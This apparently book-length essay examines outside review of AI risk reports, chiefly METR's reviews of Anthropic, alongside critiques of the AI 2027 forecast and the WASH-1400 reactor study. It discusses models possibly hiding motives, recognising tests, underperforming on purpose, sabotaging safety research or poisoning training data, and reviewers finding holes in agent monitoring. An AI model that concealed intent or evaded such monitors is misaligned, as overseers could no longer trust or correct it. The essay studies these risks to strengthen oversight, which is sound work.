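METR explains its method in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The reviewers pick out a report's major claims and rate each one on three criteria. Analytical rigour covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the company is realistic about how strong its evidence is. Adequacy of information covers whether the company presents its evidence clearly or leaves gaps it could easily fill. Agreement is whether METR itself thinks strong evidence supports the claim, wherever that evidence comes from.

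The reviewers also grade each objection by its effect on the report's key conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the conclusion. A critical issue probably affects the conclusion.

| Claim by Anthropic | Rigour | Information | METR's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 adds very little catastrophic risk (2025) | Significant issue | Significant issue | Agree |
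| Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks (2025) | Significant issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields (May 2026) | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| That is enough to consider the risk from automated research low (May 2026) | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low (May 2026) | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

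The severity scale is roughly a verbal version of a switching value, because each grade depends on whether the objection could reverse the conclusion. But METR grades each objection separately, so the scale, like one-at-a-time analysis, can miss cases where several significant issues share a cause and could together be critical.

A grade also depends on what the reviewers know from other sources. In May 2026 METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but recorded no critical issue, because it had other reasons to believe the conclusion. Without those reasons, METR would probably have asked for much more information, and it would have called some issues critical if Anthropic's answers had been inadequate. Someone who judged the report only by its number of critical issues would therefore miss that it doesn't establish its main point.

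### The assurance checklist

Some of the assumptions METR relies on concern how a company trained its model, and outside tests can't establish them. For example, reviewers read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) for signs of bad intentions. If the company had trained the model to keep such signs out of its reasoning, finding none would mean little.

METR therefore gives the company an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that the company either confirms or doesn't, with a short explanation for each. METR first used one with OpenAI in the summer of 2025, when it evaluated GPT-5 before release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made it more confident that its measurements of the model were not misleading. METR then asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that:

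- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a capability covered by its safety thresholds
- the model had no surprising abilities, such as learning while in use, that METR didn't know about
- the model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible piece of text and the next, where nobody could read it
- Anthropic had not penalised the model directly for writing down thoughts about scheming or deception
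- nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any point in training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected this
- METR's access was good enough to get results comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen internally

These are shared assumptions in the sense used earlier. For instance, if Anthropic had penalised the model for writing about deception, that would weaken the evidence from both monitoring and the alignment tests.

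A confirmation is still only the company's word, so METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers and object if they knew of an error. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time of publication. That person's beliefs were not substantially inconsistent with the company's answers, which is weak evidence that the answers were accurate. If one employee in five knew of something that contradicted the answers, a single interview would miss it 80% of the time, and ten interviews would miss it about 11% of the time.

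The checklist exposed one assumption that was wrong or at least doubtful. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The company seems to have believed something that nobody had checked carefully, and nothing in this account suggests concealment.

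METR was unable to publish Anthropic's answers. Readers can see which assumptions METR thought its review depended on, but not which of them the company confirmed.

### The pilot review, October 2025

Anthropic sent METR a draft of its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 on August 20, 2025, including the passages it planned to redact. METR also received a critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team and permission to talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about what Apollo had seen in an early version of Opus 4. Anthropic and METR then exchanged questions and drafts for about two months.

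An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. Some of the final 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were removed before publication. Anthropic rewrote parts of its report and settled other points in conversation or in writing. These changes and discussions were probably the most useful result of the review, but readers of the finished report can't see most of them.

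The three significant issues that remained were these:

- Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't hide a bad motive, because it would have to plan the concealment without writing anything down. METR replied that keeping quiet about a goal might need no planning. Training could make it a habit, especially if the training had penalised such reasoning.
- For similar reasons, Opus 4 might recognise a test without reasoning about it, so Anthropic had overstated how far it could trust its alignment assessment.
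- For some routes to harm, mainly sabotage of safety research and poisoning of training data, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of the sabotage. With no precautions in place, even existing models might conceivably manage it.

The first two are linked, because if Opus 4 had a habit of silence, both the monitoring and the tests would reveal fewer problems than they should. METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because of experience with earlier models and because Opus 4's abilities were very limited. The second reason weakens as models become more capable.

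One of the minor issues METR raised is closely related to dominant assumptions. Anthropic supported its claim that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks with test results, informal early observations and the model's similarity to its predecessors, but METR couldn't tell which of these mattered most. It asked Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out to be different or wrong. METR thought one item, that users could easily trick Opus 4 into ignoring its safeguards, was barely evidence at all, because a model can be both gullible and capable.

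This omission is minor on METR's scale, since it did not threaten the conclusion. But it makes the other objections harder to grade, because a reviewer who doesn't know how much the conclusion relied on the early observations can't easily say what would follow if those observations were wrong.

METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more effective compute it had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model, although Anthropic shared some of its method. Effective compute is the amount of computation that would have been needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The estimate mattered to the claim that the model's abilities were limited.

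### Opus 4.6 and the evidence of public use

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR five passages it had redacted from the public version. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

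The main disagreement was again about the alignment assessment. METR worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. It also noted some mildly misaligned behaviour that Anthropic had missed in its assessment, and suspected that there was more.

A method ecologists use to count animals can also estimate how many kinds of bad behaviour remain undiscovered. For example, if Anthropic found 20 kinds and METR, searching separately, found 10, of which 5 were also on Anthropic's list, then Anthropic found half of what METR found. If Anthropic found half of everything, the total is about 40, and 15 kinds are still unknown to both. The real number would probably be higher, because behaviour that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other. METR did not make this calculation, but being able to make it is a good reason for reviewers to run their own search before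 they read the company's results.

METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That evidence is reasonable to rely on, but it is not available for every model. The August 2026 report also covers Model 2, which was then in use only inside Anthropic. Among the limitations in that report, Anthropic lists that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, a concern METR had raised twice.

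METR reviewed both the original Opus 4.6 report and a revision, and recommended that readers use the review of the original. This is good practice because otherwise the public would see the argument only after the reviewers had helped improve it.

### The survey of sixteen employees

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were doing so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that the tests were no longer informative. In the automated research section of its February 2026 report, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field was therefore very low.

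The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. METR graded this as a significant issue.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that "very low" means a chance of catastrophe below 0.1%, and that a catastrophe would follow in 5% of the cases where AI could replace researchers. Then the chance of replacement has to be below 2%. The survey can establish only that employees put it below 50%, which would allow a chance of catastrophe of up to 2.5%, or 25 times the limit. Even a unanimous survey of a thousand employees would not have shown that they put the chance of replacement below 2%. METR recommended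 adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write any percentage.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic still reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

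METR (2026) originally graded this as a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR considered it more accurate to say that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. It left this objection out of an updated review, which it wrote expecting Anthropic to correct the text.

The follow-up had another problem, which METR graded as minor. Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied more risk, not to anyone who had wrongly picked the lowest answer, so corrections could move the result in only one direction. METR saw summaries of the conversations, but not the conversations themselves, and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. The form's wording may also have influenced answers, because the most important question appeared under a heading about capabilities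 that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

METR also doubted that the answers were well calibrated. In earlier experiments on how AI affects software developers, it had found it hard to get accurate reports of those effects from the developers themselves. It was especially sceptical that employees could judge the most a model could do when they had hardly used it.

METR's deeper objection was to inferring the risk from the survey. AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. That would not be full automation, but it could speed up AI progress enormously. The doubtful assumption is in the structure of Anthropic's argument, which did not account for acceleration without full replacement, so a better survey about replacement would not have helped.

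METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly for reasons that were not in the report. METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model was substantially automating any dangerous field of science. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating.

### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

METR divided the August report between two reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, covered the model of misalignment with its eight numbered claims. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which is enough to test whether the conclusions follow from the claims, but not whether the claims are true. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,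 the blogger thezvi writes that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

The review of the section on automated research, published on November 5, involved far more work. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, with access to internal data and staff. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but they think it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

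The threshold is the doubling of the pace of progress described earlier. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but that it did not believe the work was yet twice as fast. METR had read both the public and private versions of the report, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

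The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate for October 2026 that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. A threshold of 2 is well inside the 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the estimate doesn't settle whether the speedup had reached it. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast, and that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

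The answer also depends on the baseline. METR compared the new pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, but according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the pre-AI pace that Anthropic's policy uses as its baseline was 20% higher than METR's baseline, a pace twice METR's baseline would be only 1.67 times Anthropic's, and the threshold would not be crossed.

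The cause of the speed-up matters less under the present rule. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of it, which would count as substantial. The verdict would change under a stricter rule that required AI alone to double the pace, because AI alone would have increased it by a factor of about 1.8.

So the decision depends on a benchmark index, a baseline and a rule about causes, and different reasonable choices of index and baseline put the result above or below the threshold. METR's word "plausible" seems right for July. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the study, made a stronger claim about the present. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her reading that the threshold "has already been crossed".

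With access to the evidence, METR got a higher estimate than the 1.7 times that Anthropic had published in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the reviewers were probably not looking for this result.

This time, staff opinions pointed the other way. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed is not the company's speed. A large speedup for individuals is compatible with a much smaller one for the company. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go about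 1.8 times faster. A company that used such polls as its main evidence in a risk report could therefore be wrong by a factor of six, and in February the main evidence had been a staff survey.

### What the company can remove

METR's agreements with Anthropic have given the company different powers over what it publishes.

| Published | Evidence METR got from Anthropic | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic removed |
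|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full report, internal critique, answers in writing and in person | Review before publication | Nothing |
| May 2026 | Supplement on the survey and internal monitoring, answers to questions | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| October 2026 | Full internal report only | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| November 2026 | Full report, extensive internal data, staff interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most useful |

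A veto can keep reviews from being published, so the published ones can't show whether it matters. For the May 2026 review, Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if it had been vetoed. Reviewers might also soften a draft because they know a veto exists. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but changed none of their conclusions. METR said it wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions, and this seems to have happened by November.

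METR found Anthropic's 2025 redactions reasonable. Anthropic had cut text that it said would help people misuse AI, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit, and it marked each cut. METR considered the scope of the cuts, the stated reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. It asked Anthropic to summarize what it had removed about the differences between models, which the company partly did.

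By November 2026 the evidence was much more sensitive. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish wrote that sharing exactly what was behind the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse, but accepted that the cuts make it harder for others to check METR's work.

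The safety argument for removing material has some force, because a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could help others accelerate it too. But the removals also serve the company's commercial interest, and an outsider cannot tell how much was removed for each reason.

Infobae reports METR's view that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Four people examined the evidence in depth, and theirs is the only independent interpretation. This is a bigger problem because the evidence was ambiguous. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News) reports that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it, and that members of METR's team disagreed among themselves. One trusted reader could have reported clear data, but when data allow several interpretations, the public loses the chance that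 someone else would have found a better one.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of rapid AI self-improvement who thought the study "is missing too much". Cotra, who is far more worried, agreed that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

METR obtained somewhat better terms when it wrote its own assessment instead of reviewing a company's. For the *Frontier Risk Report* on AI agents inside four companies, each company approved which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but METR (2026) says none had editorial control. METR could also state that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, whereas in the November study it had to state the opposite. Such statements let readers judge how much trust the conclusions require.

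### Reviewers' time and expertise

METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, where it says it lacks expertise. Those sections were affected by contractor conversations that Anthropic later discovered had gone unfiltered. METR's agreement about automated research was therefore no assurance about the filters, though a reader who saw "METR agrees" might have taken it as one.

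Small teams can find a lot in the areas they examine. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. These exercises directly tested the assumption that monitoring would catch a misaligned model, and such tests give much better evidence than a critique of the argument.

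Security professionals disagree about what six embedded reviewers can achieve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement the best news of the week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell has seen auditors of large systems find real problems in the areas they had time for and leave the rest unexamined.

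Krell's point affects how to interpret a review that finds no problems. If reviewers have time to examine 20% of a company's practices and find no problems, they have learned a good deal about that 20%, but little about the rest unless they chose the sample at random. Reviewers rarely sample at random, because it makes sense to start with the practices that look most dangerous. An assumption register would help them decide which practices to examine.

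Outside review is probably limited less by money than by a shortage of people who understand frontier AI well enough to review it and don't work for a company that builds it. METR, for example, raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

### Independence

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it uses in its research. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks refusing payment is far from enough. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. He also objects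 that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

METR has published criticism that a captured reviewer would be unlikely to publish. In May it said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November it said that the company might have crossed a threshold it had denied crossing.

But METR has also agreed with the overall rating five times out of five. We would expect this from an honest reviewer if the risks were low, and from a biased one whatever the risks were. So far nobody has had a chance to see whether METR would disagree in a worse case. A company could run a small test, much as Murray and colleagues tested their expert, by planting a few errors in a draft risk report, having a third party hold the list, and publishing how many METR caught. This would test METR's ability to find errors more than its willingness to disagree, and neither has been measured so far.

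### Embedded reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have since moved towards letting reviewers work inside them. The negotiations were difficult, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says both had sought significant control over what the reviewers could publish.

Under the terms Anthropic announced in October 2026, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. The lack of access to the architecture could matter because one item on METR's 2025 checklist was that the model does no hidden reasoning between visible pieces of text, and someone who can't see the architecture may have to take the company's word for that.

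Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get weaker terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, a chapter where Anthropic has already had to correct itself. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's terms afterwards.

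In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic (METR's terms) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Six METR staff, others on lower tiers | Four organisations |
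| Access | About the same as internal risk teams, with exclusions | Within a scope agreed with each |
| Veto over findings | No | No, they publish independently |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined, and METR may challenge it publicly | Confidential information |
| Delay | Not part of the announced terms | OpenAI may request it |

Anthropic's terms look better for depth, because METR can follow a question wherever it leads inside the company, while nothing outside the agreed scopes is examined under OpenAI's terms. The advantage of OpenAI's terms is that they involve several teams. If two teams looked at the same evidence and published separate readings, the public would no longer depend on one group's judgement of ambiguous data. But that may not happen, because the teams have separate scopes.

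Neither arrangement gives reviewers the legal powers of a bank examiner, a comparison Anthropic has used. Mother Jones points out that METR's access still depends on company policy.

Delay may be the most important of these terms, because reviews already arrive late. METR published its two reviews of the August report 14 and 16 weeks after July 15, the date the ratings applied to. By then Anthropic had finished training two newer models, codenamed Model 3 and Model 4.

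## Open publication and public comment

Readers of a published model see only what the modellers release, but any of them can rerun the calculation, change a number and post the result. By contrast, the six METR employees inside Anthropic can see evidence that nobody else can check.

Readers need the code behind a risk estimate because a write-up can describe one calculation while the code performs another. They need every input with its range and source so they can tell a measurement from a guess. Where experts supplied a value, readers also need the exact question and whatever the experts saw before answering, since a small change of wording can change the answer a great deal, as in the example of the five-step attack. SaferAI published the form of its question, so a critic who thinks benchmark tasks reveal little about real attacks can object to the question itself.

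### The growth curve in AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and, in one of the endings, kills everyone. The group supported the dates with a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The model forecasts a capability and includes no harm, so it isn't a risk model, but the risk scenario depends on it. A five-year error in the forecast would shift everything that follows in the scenario.

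The simpler of the model's two methods starts from METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a person an hour. The forecasters estimated that the 80% horizon was 15 minutes in early 2025 and was doubling every 4.5 months. They gave about a 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

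The write-up contained hardly any equations. In June 2025 titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked one out from the description and the published code. Titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist who did this in their spare time. After n doublings, the time since the start is:

time = 4.5 months × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero and the time approaches 45 months. The horizon on this curve therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user had tested this in the published code by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for superhuman coders was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

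The table applies the formula to the threshold chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, who thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years of work (about 20,000 hours). It leaves out any speed-up from AI helping with AI research, which the full model includes.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Starting from 15 minutes | Starting from 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary exponential) | 73 months | 234 months |
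| 5% | 51 months | 84 months |
| 10% (the model's value) | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 28 months | 30 months |

The 10% figure matters a great deal, and at that value the starting horizon has little effect. The forecasters gave the 10% no range and, according to titotal, no explanation. Because it had no range, a variance-based sensitivity analysis would have attributed none of the forecast's spread to it.

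The data didn't determine the shape of the curve either. Titotal found that two curves with three parameters each fitted METR's 11 data points about equally well. By 2030, one reaches an infinite horizon and the other reaches a horizon of a few months.

Some other problems came to light only because the code was public. The group's preferred method began with RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering. The write-up showed a curve fitted to AI systems' scores, which implied that AI would match the best humans between early 2026 and early 2027. But the code used a range that each forecaster had entered by hand, not the curve. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Titotal first called this a falsehood, then found the ranges in a table in the write-up and apologised, but still thought the text gave the wrong impression.

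The group had also publicised a graph on which new AI models landed right on the predicted curve. The forecasting model hadn't produced that curve, which used 15% instead of 10%. Lifland checked the curve against simulations and agreed that it wasn't representative. He said the new models would have been slightly ahead of the correct curve.

### The reply and the later models

Lifland replied under the critique for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of the scenario, and awarded titotal $500. He conceded several errors but defended the model as the "least bad" one available. He thought forecasters should include every factor that matters, even when they have no data and must guess.

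Titotal thought that the extra factors made the model worse, since a model with many free parameters and few data points can give almost any answer. Lifland has a point, because leaving a factor out usually means assuming that it has no effect. But a guessed factor needs a range, and the most influential guess had none until Lifland posted an update shortly before the critique appeared.

Another commenter argued that if the result is very sensitive to parameters chosen by feel, the forecasters might as well have drawn the graph by hand. Lifland admitted that he had probably fitted the parameters to his existing beliefs to some extent, but said the model had also changed those beliefs. He was reluctant to add a prominent warning about the guesses because some readers might then dismiss the forecast altogether.

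| Criticism | Reply | What happened to the model |
|---|---|---|
| The publicised graph didn't come from the model | Agreed | Lifland promised to correct it |
| Shorter delays before release are no reason to expect faster growth | Agreed | Lifland dropped the argument |
| The 10% had no range | Already changed | The updated model had a range |
| The choice of curve is arbitrary | Partly agreed | Later versions kept it but let users switch it off |
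| The formula for AI's help with research implies that progress was implausibly slow in 2022 | No detailed answer | The December 2025 model replaced it |

The last row turned out to matter most. Lifland wrote that they hadn't had time to examine that part of the critique and probably wouldn't, since it mostly concerned the old version. Six months later, AI Futures Project compared its new model with the old one in *AI Futures Model* (2025). With median values and the superexponential curve, the date for superhuman coders had moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before that point, partly because the new model corrected a bug in how the old one filled in AI's help between the present and the arrival of superhuman coders. Updated parameters, slower growth in computing power and staff, and a new term for the computing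 power that experiments need each added about a year.

Lifland's median for human-expert-level AI moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of "corrections to our timelines model" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*). It isn't clear how much of this change the critique caused. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not significantly change his median, then crossed that out and called a significant change plausible.

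With Kokotajlo's values, replacing the curve with an ordinary exponential still delays the forecast for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. AI Futures Project acknowledged in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that disagreement about the curve could lead to "vastly different predictions" and added two other ways to forecast the same milestone. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI now doubles their speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If AI now makes programmers only 4% faster, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives 44 months. This method does not use the disputed curve, and anyone can check the arithmetic with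 a calculator.

None of this means that *AI 2027* was far off. The group estimated in the same update that real progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Titotal objected to the reasons given for the forecast, and weak reasons can still lead to a roughly correct date. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a third reader welcomed the critique but thought Titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

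### SaferAI's invitation to disagree

SaferAI published its cyber estimates so that experts could say exactly where they disagreed. In the main exchange that followed, on the forum LessWrong, the critic discussed earlier questioned the whole approach, but nobody disputed any of the numbers. The critic would rather ask experts to estimate the yearly damage directly than multiply their answers to narrow questions.

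To support its position, SaferAI cited a standard textbook on eliciting probabilities, which points to studies from 1988 to 1996 in which people gave better estimates when they broke a question into parts. SaferAI acknowledged that these studies are old and may not apply to this kind of modelling.

Whether splitting helps depends on how the errors combine. Suppose an expert can estimate the yearly damage to within a factor of 10 either way, and each of the four factors to within a factor of 3. If the four errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of 9, so splitting gains almost nothing. If the expert knows each factor to within a factor of 2 and the errors are still independent, the product is uncertain by only a factor of 4. But if the expert is consistently too high or too low, errors of a factor of 3 compound to a factor of 81. These calculations all assume that the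 four factors capture everything important, which the critic doubts.

More narrowly, the critic objected that an expert who has seen a detailed description of an AI system knows more about it than can be learned from its benchmark scores, and doubted that such scores are much of a guide to the likely impact of Claude Mythos Preview. SaferAI agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation. Its own experts had complained that some benchmark tasks had little to do with the attack steps they were estimating. SaferAI said it was working on adding more realistic simulated networks, transcripts of AI behaviour and records of incidents, and hoped to use direct estimates of the total to calibrate the detailed ones.

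The publication revealed a disagreement, though a different kind from the one SaferAI had asked for. Comparing the two kinds of estimate could settle it, but SaferAI puts the cost of human estimates for a single scenario at $10,000 and the time needed at eight weeks.

### The reactor study and its critics

WASH-1400, the reactor study mentioned earlier, received public comment on a much larger scale, both before and after the NRC published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes a team of more than 50 contractors and staff under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor. The commission circulated a draft in April 1974 and received more than 1,800 pages of comments.

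The final version appeared in October 1975. Hendrie (1979), by then the NRC's chairman, told Congress that the press release said the team had carefully considered all the comments. The release also said that someone living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being fatally injured in a reactor accident. Critics objected to the numbers and to the way the team had handled comments on the draft. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the study's use as proof that reactors were safe. After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study, especially its Executive Summary, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members held a wide range of views on nuclear safety and worked for a year.

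Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found that the Reactor Safety Study team had sometimes ignored or evaded sound comments. Commenters had also struggled because the study's calculations were so hard to follow. Its Executive Summary, which the public and policymakers read most, understated both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty about how likely they were.

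The reviewers couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the error ranges were too narrow. The reasons included sparse data, poor statistics and weak treatment of common causes, such as a fire that disables several safety systems at once. Lewis said in an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty. The electric power industry's research institute, however, argued in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's figures were most likely pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

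One of the errors resembles the dispute over the *AI 2027* curve. In a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, four relief valves failed after five and a half hours because they had all run out of air from a shared tank. The study calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner, using an exponential formula that ignored why valves fail. The reviewers pointed out that by the same formula, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank would have about a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

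The reviewers were surprised by how few commenters had written about human error, which had a large effect on the results. None of the reviewers was an expert on human error, so they relied on outside advice.

Lewis and colleagues still recommended wider use of the study's diagrams of how failures combine, and praised its finding about minor events such as small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors. In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review, withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable. Staff could still use parts of the study where the data were adequate, and could compare designs with it, but could no longer make its probabilities the main basis for a decision. The NRC also told staff to find out which past decisions had relied on the study, to send the review to everyone known to have received the study, and never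 to distribute the study without the review.

When the NRC drafted an updated study in 1989, it asked for a peer review of the methods and conclusions, according to its foreword to the results.

### Who comments

Both cases support the objection that few people can comment well. The group says hundreds of people had reviewed *AI 2027* before publication. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader describes setting the probability of the strange curve to nearly zero in the code, but missing most of what titotal found.

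Whether public comment catches a flaw depends more on what readers examine than on how many there are. If each of 300 readers has a 1% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that they all miss it is 5%. If the flaw is visible only in the code and only 10 of them open it, that chance rises to 90%. Modellers can make flaws more likely to be found by asking for comments on particular assumptions, which they could choose from an assumption register.

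One commenter told titotal that people who have worked at the top AI companies are best placed to choose a model's assumptions. That may be true for assumptions about how fast AI research will speed up. But someone without that experience can use algebra to find that a curve reaches infinity after 45 months, or read the code patiently and find that it ignores a fitted curve.

Paying critics would attract more of them. Titotal's $500 was a token payment for an article almost as long as the write-up it criticised. A larger prize, announced in advance for the error that changes the result most, would steer critics towards dominant assumptions. A prize for each error would also reward finding typing mistakes. Someone other than the modellers should pick the winner, since the modellers have a reason to call a serious error minor.

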